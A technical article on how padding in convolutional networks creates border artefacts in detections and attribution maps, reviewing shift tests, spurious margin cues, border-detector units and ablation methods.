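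A crop has more side effects than a shift. It removes evidence from up to four sides and changes the size of the image. If the experimenter cuts a 192-pixel square from a 224-pixel image and enlarges it to the original size, every object becomes 17% wider and taller, so a change in the map may be due to scale. If the crop stays at 192 pixels, the final map of a ResNet shrinks from 7 by 7 to 6 by 6 cells. The outer ring then holds 56% of the cells instead of 49%, so the border ratio needs a new baseline. The new size may also change whether the padding is applied evenly on all sides.

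These side effects make individual examples hard to interpret. *Position, Padding and Predictions* opens with examples from a network that marks the most eye-catching region of an image. Cropping the images slightly moved the same features to the right relative to the centre, and the network then chose noticeably different regions. The paper presents this as a sign that the network uses position, and the decoding tests make that plausible. But the crop also removed some of the scene, and which region is most eye-catching may depend on what else is in view. Comparing two windows of equal size, one shifted from the other, would still change the scene at the edges, but it would keep the scale and frame size the same.

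### The traffic light that disappeared

The most complete shift test began with an unexplained failure in a traffic-light detector studied by Alsallakh and colleagues. The detector would find a small but clearly visible light with a high score in one video frame, then miss it completely in the next. The main difference between the frames was a slight vertical shift as the car moved forward.

At each position in a 45 by 80 grid, the detector uses 512 feature maps to compute a "traffic light" score and a "background" score for possible small objects. Alsallakh and colleagues first looked at these scores for an image of zeros. The detector correctly classified every position as background, but in a band near the top, the background score was higher than elsewhere and the traffic-light score was lower. A traffic light in this band would therefore need much stronger evidence to be detected. The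 band matched the lines that padding had produced in the feature maps.

They then took a road scene with a clearly visible traffic light inside the band. The detector scored the light at 7%, far below the detection threshold. When they moved the whole scene up or down so that the light left the band, the score was high. To check that this was not specific to one scene, they made test images, each with a single traffic light in a different position, and plotted the scores as a map. The detector failed in exactly the positions where the light lay in the band.

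Moving the scene alone would have left other explanations open, because a small shift also changes where the light sits relative to the detector's grid of positions. A grid effect would repeat across the whole image, but the score map shows a single band and only a mild repeating pattern, which largely rules out this explanation.

Replacing the zeros with symmetric padding made the score map much more even, and the detector found lights in the former blind spot. Lights near the right and bottom borders remained hard to detect, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to uneven padding. They also retrained the detector with symmetric padding. The table shows its average precision, a measure that combines missed lights and false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least the stated amount.

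| Required overlap | Zero padding | Symmetric padding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 50% | 49.58% | 57% |
| 75% | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 90% | 0.007% | 0.02% |

The gain is larger at 50% overlap than at 20%, so the new padding seems to have improved box placement as well as the number of lights found. This fits the scores for the image of zeros, where the lines also distorted the proposed boxes. Alsallakh and colleagues report only one result for each padding, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but the score maps don't depend on that comparison.

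The blind spot also suggests that some faults are easy to miss in attribution maps. It suppressed the response to something the network should have detected, so an experimenter who examined only successful detections would have had little reason to look for it. A rim is easier to notice because it appears on the map as importance that should not be there.

More recent results on detectors are milder. *ContextShift* (2026) moved objects within their scenes and tested five detectors on 1,355 images. The detectors made 9.3% fewer predictions per image on average, and moving objects did less harm than rotating or resizing them. The benchmark does not examine padding, though, and averaging over many positions could hide a narrow band like the one in the traffic-light detector. Nobody seems to have published a comparable score map for a convolutional detector from 2025 or 2026.

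### Objects that never reached the edge in training

A network may also behave differently at the border because its training images had few objects there. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, separated this from the effect of padding. They trained U-Nets to find and identify handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. For five networks, the training images had digits only in the central 30% of the width and height, and for another five, only outside the central 70%. Every digit was fully visible. The table gives the average test loss (lower is better).

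| Trained with digits | Tested at the centre | Tested at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 0.00041 | 6.97 |
| At the edge | 0.00069 | 0.00042 |

Training at the edge prepared the networks well for the centre, but training at the centre left them almost helpless at the edge. The loss rose roughly 16,000-fold. (The ratio is so large partly because the loss at the centre is close to zero.)

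To see whether the networks' attributions changed too, Szabó and Horváth moved each digit and its background by many distances and computed a saliency map each time. They plotted the size of each map's absolute difference from the central-position map against the direction and distance of the move. The difference became large as digits approached the edge in the centre-trained networks, but not in the edge-trained networks.

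The paper does not describe aligning the maps to the content before subtracting them. Without alignment, part of the difference comes from the digit's movement, so the size of the difference for a single network is hard to interpret. The contrast between the two groups is better evidence, since the digits moved in the same way for both.

With circular padding, the large differences at the edge disappeared, and the networks' loss in the outermost band was at most 0.0017, even when the training digits appeared only in the central 10% of the width and height. The lack of examples at the edge therefore caused the failure only because zero padding made the edge look different from the rest of the image.

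Szabó and Horváth found a similar failure in pretrained ImageNet classifiers, but this result is harder to interpret. They chose 100 images from ten classes and shifted each one so that the object ended up at the boundary, with pixels that left the frame on one side wrapping around to the other. For one picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, VGG-16's confidence in the correct label fell from 66% to 6.7%, and the network classified it as a mud turtle. The table compares accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set with accuracy on the 100 shifted images.

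| Network | Version | Ordinary images | Objects at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Zero padding | 70.8% | 7% |
| VGG-16 | Zero padding, trained on shifted images | 66.4% | 62% |
| VGG-16 | Circular padding | 70.6% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Zero padding | 72.1% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | Zero padding, trained on shifted images | 66.75% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | Circular padding | 71.8% | 65% |

A fall to 5% is surprising because Kayhan and van Gemert's ResNet-50 gave the same class to nine out of ten pairs of shifted images. However, they did not deliberately shift objects to the edge or wrap the image round. A periodic shift does wrap the image, which puts a seam inside it. Szabó and Horváth argue that the seam did not cause the fall, because small shifts also create one and hardly affect the result. But a small shift leaves the seam near the edge, while a larger one moves it towards the middle,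 where it may affect the result more.

Circular padding does well partly because the test uses periodic shifts. Both join opposite edges of the image, so a ResNet with circular padding and global average pooling must give exactly the same scores after a periodic shift of 32 pixels. Its 65% is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an object at the edge of a real photograph. The networks trained on shifted images provide better evidence. They kept their zero padding and still reached 61% or 62%, so zeros at the border do not prevent recognition if the training images contain enough objects there.

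### Margins added to aeroplane photographs

Attributions sometimes assign importance to border pixels that are part of the input but should not count as evidence. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a case in a network that labels photographs with 20 classes from the PASCAL VOC collection. Because the network needed square inputs, the researchers had shrunk each training photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, copied the outermost pixels outwards until the image was square, and cut out pieces of 227 by 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph would get 32-pixel margins at the top and bottom, and the central piece would keep about half of each.

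Inspecting relevance maps one at a time for all 20 classes had not revealed a problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues then used a method they call spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which looks for groups of similar maps. It computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks each map to 20 by 20 cells and links it to the maps most like it. If W records the links and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links for each map, the method calculates the eigenvalues of a normalised version of

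L = D − W

Each completely separate group of maps gives one eigenvalue of zero. In practice the groups are loosely connected, so the experimenter looks for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump, then examines the groups by eye.

The eigenvalues for the aeroplane class had unusually large gaps. One small group contained photographs of aeroplanes against a blue sky, with relevance along the top and bottom borders. Making such an image square by copying its edges outwards produces a smooth blue margin, so Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to associate smooth margins with aeroplanes. They tested this by making the images square in other ways.

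| Way of making the image square | Average change in the aeroplane score on aeroplane images |
|---|---|
| Copied edge pixels | Reference |
| Sky-blue margin | Smaller fall than with cropping |
| Central square crop, no margin | Fall |
| Mirrored content | Fall |
| Margin in one random colour | Much larger fall than with sky blue |
| Random noise | Largest fall |

The noise removed the relevance from the border and left the relevance in the photograph almost unchanged. In two examples, the sky-blue margin slightly raised the score and strengthened or created relevance at the border, although the margin's blue did not match the sky in the picture.

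No single row proves the explanation. Noise adds detail that the network had never seen in a margin, so its effect may be larger than that of removing the smooth area alone. The square crop removes the margin, but it also enlarges the aeroplane and can cut off its wings. The two plain margins make a better comparison because both are smooth. The larger fall with random colours shows that colour matters, and the still larger fall with noise suggests that smoothness does too.

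The strongest support comes from images without aeroplanes, because a higher aeroplane score cannot come from a better view of an aeroplane. Plain margins of a suitable colour raised the score on these images, while mirrored content, cropping and noise lowered it. The increase was greater for about 3,800 landscape photographs, with margins at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait ones, with margins at the sides. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that this reflects how people photograph aeroplanes, with the camera tilted upwards and no buildings or trees in view.

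Most of the network's relevance for the aeroplane class fell on the aeroplanes rather than the margins. Its average precision for the class was 88%, the second highest of the 20 classes. The good test results did not reveal its use of the margins because the test images had the same kind of margin. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky could cause many false alarms.

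These margins differ from the padding inside the layers, though both are often called padding. A margin is part of the input, so it can receive attribution directly, and it is added only once, before the first layer. Zero padding is added again at layer after layer and normally receives no attribution. Changing the type of padding in the layers would therefore leave the blue margins in place, while preparing the images differently would remove them.

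The result of the shift test also depends on whether the margins are added before or after the shift. If the experimenter shifts the finished square image, the margins move with the photograph and the importance appears to follow the content. If the experimenter shifts the photograph before adding the margins, the margins are still at the frame and the importance appears to follow the border. Testing both versions shows whether the preparation of the images is involved.

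### Tags, rulers and small sets of pixels

Real marks near the edge can mislead a classifier too. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their network with an older classifier, based on Fisher vectors, which had learned to recognise horses largely from a copyright tag. The tag appeared at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing it from one of these made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the classifier report one. The neural network did not use the tag. Editing a suspicious object out of one image and into another usefully complements the shift test, because it changes the evidence without moving anything else.

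*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier skin-cancer classifier that did well on test data but relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had included when they already suspected cancer. A ruler beside a mole can easily end up near the edge of the picture, where its importance might be mistaken for a border artefact. In a shift test, that importance would move with the ruler. The experimenter would rightly call it content-driven, but the classifier would still be using the wrong evidence.

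Carter and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a confident classification. Their method repeatedly hides the pixels that matter least and stops before the confidence falls below a threshold. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the remaining pixels were often at the image borders, and people could not recognise anything in such sparse sets. New networks trained on only 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet image lost little accuracy, which Carter and colleagues take as evidence that these pixels contain real statistical signals.

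This may overstate how informative the border pixels themselves are. The original network chose which pixels to keep, so their arrangement could indicate its prediction even if their colours did not. The method also replaces hidden pixels with the average colour, which has the same value as zero padding in the first layer. A few visible pixels at the edge then lie between two areas of zeros, which never happens in ordinary photographs.

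The selection procedure can itself create a border pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pixels that mattered most to a ResNet-20 seemed to gather along the bottom edge, but Carter and colleagues traced this to how their program broke ties between equally important pixels. Changing the tie-breaking rule would expose the fault, but shifting the images and repeating the selection would not, because the chosen pixels would stay at the bottom, as they would if the network relied on the border.

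## Ablating units that respond to the border

Ablating units one at a time or in small groups can identify which ones cause a network to assign importance to the image border. Shifting the image or changing the padding can show that the importance comes from the border, but not which units are responsible. The result of an ablation depends on which units the experimenter picks, what value replaces their activations and which other units serve as a comparison.

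### Why one unit can matter mostly at the rim

If a unit is active only along the border, removing it mainly changes the cells near the border. Suppose its feature map is 5 0 0 0 5 and the next layer has a kernel of three ones. The unit adds 5 5 0 5 5 to that layer's output, so setting the unit to zero changes every cell except the middle one.

This pattern doesn't prove that the unit detects the border, because a unit that responds to sky would give a similar result on ordinary photographs, where the sky is usually at the top. A border detector responds to the padding itself, whatever the picture shows. The table gives four checks that help distinguish the two.

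| Check | Border detector | Unit whose content lies at the border |
|---|---|---|
| Use noise images | Rim stays | Rim disappears |
| Give this unit reflection padding | Rim weakens | Little change |
| Move the content inwards | Response stays at the frame | Response moves with the content |
| Insert a line of zeros into the unit's input | New response along the line | Usually no such response |

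The last check works because a unit's output depends only on the values under its kernel, whether or not they include padding, so the same values produce the same output in the middle of the map. *Padding Aware Neurons* describes border detectors as edge detectors that respond most when the edge lies towards the side of the kernel. A padding edge always lies there, whereas ordinary edge detectors respond most to an edge in the middle of the kernel.

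The paper warns that a line of zeros added to an image would activate these detectors, but it doesn't report a test. None of the three networks it examined had a border detector in the first layer, and the line would no longer consist of zeros by the time it reached a deeper layer. It is therefore better to insert the zeros directly into the feature maps that enter the detector's layer.

### Finding border detectors

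*Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) searches for these units by their activations, because kernels with many input channels are hard to interpret. The method has four steps.

1. Run a batch of photographs through the network. For each unit, collect the activations in the top row, the bottom row, the left column, the right column and the remaining centre.
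2. Compare each of the four sides with the centre, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
3. Repeat the comparison with only the k highest centre values, and then with only the k lowest, where k is the number of values on that side.
4. Label the unit a border detector if a side scores above 0.5 in step 2 and in at least one of the comparisons in step 3.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

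D = maxₓ |F_side(x) − F_centre(x)|

F(x) is the share of activations at or below x. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Step 3 uses a one-sided version, which counts a gap only if the side's values are more extreme than the centre's.

Step 3 is necessary because an ordinary edge detector would pass step 2. Every cell along a side contains a padding edge, while most cells in the centre contain no edge. The table shows two invented units on a 6 by 6 map, where a side has six cells and the centre has 16.

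| Unit | Values on one side | Values in the centre | D, whole centre | D, six highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edge detector | 6 6 6 7 7 7 | Ten zeros, then 6 6 6 7 7 7 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Border detector | 6 6 6 7 7 7 | Ten zeros, then 3 3 3 4 4 4 | 1 | 1 |

One unit in ResNet-50 scored 0.53 when its values along the top edge were compared with the whole centre, but 0 when they were compared with only the lowest centre values, so the method rejected it.

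### How many there are

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues applied the method to three pretrained ImageNet classifiers, leaving out layers with 1 by 1 kernels.

| Network | Border detectors | Share of units examined | Detectors of a single side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% | 60 (74%) |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% | Unclear |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% | 37 (64%) |

The paper's breakdown by side for MobileNetV3 adds up to 193 units instead of 138. The paper also reports 193 detectors in ResNet-50 at a threshold of 0.4, so the mismatch may be a copying error. The increase from 81 to 193 in ResNet-50 shows that the count depends strongly on the threshold.

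The method is less strict in deep layers. On a 56 by 56 map, the k highest values are the top 2% of the centre. On a 7 by 7 map, they are 7 of 25 values, or 28%, so a side doesn't have to stand out nearly as much to pass. With a 224-pixel input, 40 of ResNet-50's 81 detectors are in layers with 7 by 7 maps. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less reliable on small maps.

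Some of the 81 units may respond to content instead of padding. Among the single-side detectors, 32 of the 60 in ResNet-50 and 24 of the 37 in GoogLeNet respond to the bottom. Photographs often have ground or a tabletop there, and on a 7 by 7 map, a unit that responds to these could pass both comparisons if they fill only the last row of cells. Uneven padding is an unlikely reason for the imbalance, because it should also affect left and right differently, and the left and right counts are similar (8 and 10 in ResNet-50, 4 and 2 in GoogLeNet). Repeating the search with noise images would help exclude units that respond to content.

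Reflection padding provides good evidence that the individual detectors illustrated in the paper respond to the zero padding. One had unusually low activations on all four sides, and another had high activations on the left and somewhat lower ones on the right. When the researchers replaced the zeros with reflection padding, both units' border activations became indistinguishable from those in the centre. The paper doesn't report how many of the 81 units stopped responding to the border with reflection padding.

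Some of the activations in these examples are negative, so the test must use values from before the ReLU. A unit can therefore stand out at the border in this test but have no effect on later layers, if the ReLU sets all its values to zero. Checking the activations after the ReLU would reveal such units.

The detectors are concentrated in a few layers. Three layers contain 56 of ResNet-50's 81 detectors, and each is the next 3 by 3 layer after one with a stride of 2. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that the explicit border signal fades as it mixes with other features, so the network has to detect the padding again at intervals. The spacing of these layers fits this idea, but shrinking the feature maps may also make the border stand out more. No one seems to have repeated the count on a convolutional network from 2025 or 2026.

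### Units that respond one row inside the edge

The method misses units that respond near the border but not at it. For example, one unit in ResNet-50 is active mainly in the second row from the top. Its 3 by 3 kernel covers no padding there, so the border signal must come from an earlier layer. The previous 3 by 3 layer is a likely source, since it has 16 border detectors.

Two steps are enough to produce a response one cell inside the border. Suppose a detector of the left border outputs 1 0 0 0 0 0 0. In the next layer, the kernel (1, 0, 0), applied without flipping, copies each value one cell to the right and gives 0 1 0 0 0 0 0.

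The second-row unit passed the first comparison with a score of 0.66 but scored 0 in the second. The method counts the second row as part of the centre, so the unit's strongest responses were among the centre values used for comparison. Plotting the average activation at each distance from the border would reveal such units.

This unit's second-row response disappeared when the researchers removed the zero padding. Giving reflection padding to this unit alone would not remove the response, because the signal reaches the unit through real cells. An experimenter who changes the padding for one unit at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that the unit responds to content.

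### Changing the padding of 81 units

To find out whether border detectors affect the output, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues gave ResNet-50's 81 detectors reflection padding and kept zero padding everywhere else. This is more specific than ablation because it removes the zeros from a unit's direct input but keeps the unit's responses to edges inside the picture. As a control, they made the same change to 81 randomly chosen units that were not border detectors, matching the number of detectors in each layer.

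As in the whole-network swap, they divided each class's total probability over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by its total in the original network, and called this ratio the odds. The odds ranged from 0.91, for classes including drum, to 1.10, for cheetah. They fell by more than 7% for 25 classes, none of them animals, and rose by more than 7% for 12, all animals except sliding door. In the control, most classes hardly changed. The pattern was clearer than in the whole-network swap.

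Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the network uses padding as evidence against animals and for some other classes. They suggest that animal photographs may be better framed, or that padding may help the network to memorise difficult training images, but they tested neither idea. The gains and losses are not independent findings, because the probabilities for each image add up to 1 and a gain for animals therefore requires a loss for other classes.

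The effect on individual predictions was small. The researchers ranked the images by how much the change of padding altered their class scores, adding up the absolute differences over all classes. Of the 5,000 most affected images, only 67 (1.3%) received a different prediction. Each of the 30 most affected images was assigned the same wrong class before and after the change.

The class ratios can change a lot even when few predictions change. With 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, the average class has a total probability of 50. This total would fall by 9%, as drum's did, if the class's probability were just 0.00009 lower on every image. The detectors may therefore shift the network's general preference for certain classes while determining its prediction for only a few images.

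The control confirms that the border detectors respond to padding, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them more than on other units. When the border detectors got reflection padding, the 5,000th most affected image changed by about 4 units, while only 13 images changed that much when random units got it instead. But the researchers had selected the border detectors because they respond distinctively at the padding, so changing the padding should alter their activations more than those of random units. The paper also describes only one random set, and random units can have effects of their own. In the control, 12 of the 13 most affected images were wrongly classified as tench, a kind of fish.

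Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, control for the difference in size. They replaced the output of one block of layers with its average and recorded how this changed the activations. They then applied the same change with its channels shuffled, which kept its size and location but removed its link to what the block had computed. In the smallest of three MambaVision models, the shuffled changes did almost as much damage as the real ones. In DeiT-Small, a transformer, the real changes lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled ones, so the control can detect the effect of content.

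Kousar and Zia's idea would suit this experiment, although they did not study padding. The experimenter would record how reflection padding changes the 81 feature maps and add the same changes to random units in the same layers. If the predictions changed just as much, the size and location of the disturbance would explain the result, rather than the border signal.

A unit's distinctive response is a poor guide to its importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in several networks and compared the damage with how selectively each unit responded to one class. In their CIFAR-10 networks, more selective units tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.43), mainly because of the early layers. They did not measure selectivity for the border, but a distinctive border response could be misleading in the same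 way.

### How the replacement value changes the result

The replacement value matters especially at the border. Suppose an ablation sets a unit's activation to 2 in each of five cells. If the next layer has zero padding and a kernel of three ones, its output is 4 6 6 6 4. The padding creates a border pattern even though the replacement value is the same everywhere. Replacing the activation with zero avoids this, because the output is then zero everywhere.

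The table shows three common replacements applied to the border detector's output, 5 0 0 0 5, assuming the detector responds identically to every image. The mean of this output over all five cells is 2.

| Replacement | Unit's map | Next layer's output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 0 0 0 5 | 5 5 0 5 5 | |
| Zero | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | −5 −5 0 −5 −5 |
| Overall mean | 2 2 2 2 2 | 4 6 6 6 4 | −1 1 6 1 −1 |
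| Mean at each position | 5 0 0 0 5 | 5 5 0 5 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

Zero ablation shows the unit's effect at the rim, as expected. Replacing the activation with its overall mean makes the largest changes in the middle, where the unit was never active, so a map of the changes would be misleading. Replacing it with its mean at each position changes nothing, even if the network depends heavily on the unit.

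Replacing activations with their position-by-position mean is useful because it keeps the fixed border pattern and removes only what varies between images. If zero ablation does much more damage at the border than this replacement, the network probably relies on the fixed pattern. If the two do similar damage, the variation between images probably matters more. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the same kind of mean for text, averaging over 20,000 samples at each word position.

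A fixed pattern can also come from the composition of photographs. A sky detector has a high average in the top row, so the mean at each position would preserve its response there too. Calculating the mean from noise images avoids this effect. Rotating the photographs by random quarter turns would spread the sky over all four sides, but the network would then receive pictures unlike those it was trained on.

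Zero is not a neutral replacement value either. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing feature maps with their mean at each position did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero. They point out that setting a unit to a value it rarely produces is likely to harm performance. After a ReLU, many units are zero on most images and large on a few, so their mean may be a rare value, but zero would be rare for a unit that is nearly always active.

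The experimenter also has to choose where to make the replacement. In a ResNet, normalisation and a ReLU usually follow the convolution. If the experimenter sets the convolution's output to zero, the normalisation can turn it into a positive constant, and the next layer's padding then creates the border pattern that zero ablation was supposed to avoid. Setting the activation to zero after the ReLU prevents this.

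### Ablating the ring and the centre separately

An experimenter can find out where a unit's activity matters by ablating it in different regions and comparing the results. *GAN Dissection* (2018) used this kind of ablation on a network that generates images, and removed trees from the picture by setting selected units to zero at selected locations.

A 14 by 14 feature map is convenient for a border test because its outermost ring can be compared with a central region of the same size. The ring has 52 of the 196 cells, and the central 8 by 8 block also has 52 once three cells are left out at each corner. The experimenter sets the border detectors to zero first in the ring and then in the centre, and records how much the score for a fixed class falls each time. The experimenter then repeats the test on random units from the same layer with similar average activations. The figures below are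 invented.

| Units | Fall in score, ring | Fall in score, centre |
|---|---|---|
| Border detectors | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Matched random units | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Ablating the random units has an effect 0.2 smaller in the ring than in the centre, as expected if the object is in the centre. Ablating the border detectors has an effect 0.7 larger in the ring. The difference between these two values, 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9, is the part of the ring's effect that is specific to the border detectors.

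It takes several random sets of units to judge whether such a difference could be due to chance. Border detectors are also more active in the ring by definition, so zeroing them there changes the activations more than zeroing other units does. Adding the same change to other units, as in Kousar and Zia's control, would test whether the size of the change fully explains the difference.

The next step is to repeat the ablation, this time replacing each unit's activation with its mean at each position, calculated from noise images. If the fall in the ring shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, most of the original fall came from the fixed border pattern. If it stays near 0.9, the units probably matter because of something that varies between pictures, such as real evidence at the edge.

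A small effect in the ring would not rule out importance driven by the border, because in a deep layer the border signal may already have spread to the centre through other units.

No published study appears to have compared ablating border detectors in the ring with ablating them in the centre. In the closest experiment, Islam and colleagues removed position-encoding channels from a segmentation network and scored the left, right and central halves of street scenes separately. Removing these channels lowered the scores more than removing random ones in all three regions. In the paper's examples, the network had particular difficulty with small, thin objects near the left and right edges. But the channels were removed everywhere at once, and all three regions include parts of the top and bottom borders, so the scores can't separate the effect of the ring from that of the centre.

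### Banded weights in the last layer

A unit can also make the border important without being especially active there. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The weights vary from the top to the bottom of each kernel but little from left to right. Training on images rotated by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so they come from the vertical arrangement of the photographs, not from a fault in the training.

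Removing global average pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG-19. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard. Alsallakh and colleagues add that the stripes resemble the average ImageNet image, whose top and bottom differ in brightness. They take this resemblance as confirmation that the training data play a role, although the rotation experiment is better evidence.

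A simple case shows how stripes could make the border important. Suppose the column 3, 5, 8, 4, 1 passes through the vertical kernel (1, 0, −1), applied without flipping and with zero padding. The outputs are −5, −5, 1, 7, 4. Their sum is 2, which is the top value minus the bottom value (3 − 1), because every other value is added once and subtracted once. If global average pooling follows directly, the pooled result depends only on the top and bottom rows, and a gradient map would be zero everywhere else.

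Real networks have ReLUs and other layers before the pooling, so the cancellation would be only partial. The effect also doesn't require zeros, since reflect and replicate padding leave a difference between the top and bottom with this kernel too. Only circular padding makes the sum exactly zero. *Weight Banding* reports no padding tests or unit ablations, so it is not known whether striped kernels contribute to the rims on real attribution maps. Ablating the striped units and checking whether the top and bottom of the map fade would be a direct test.
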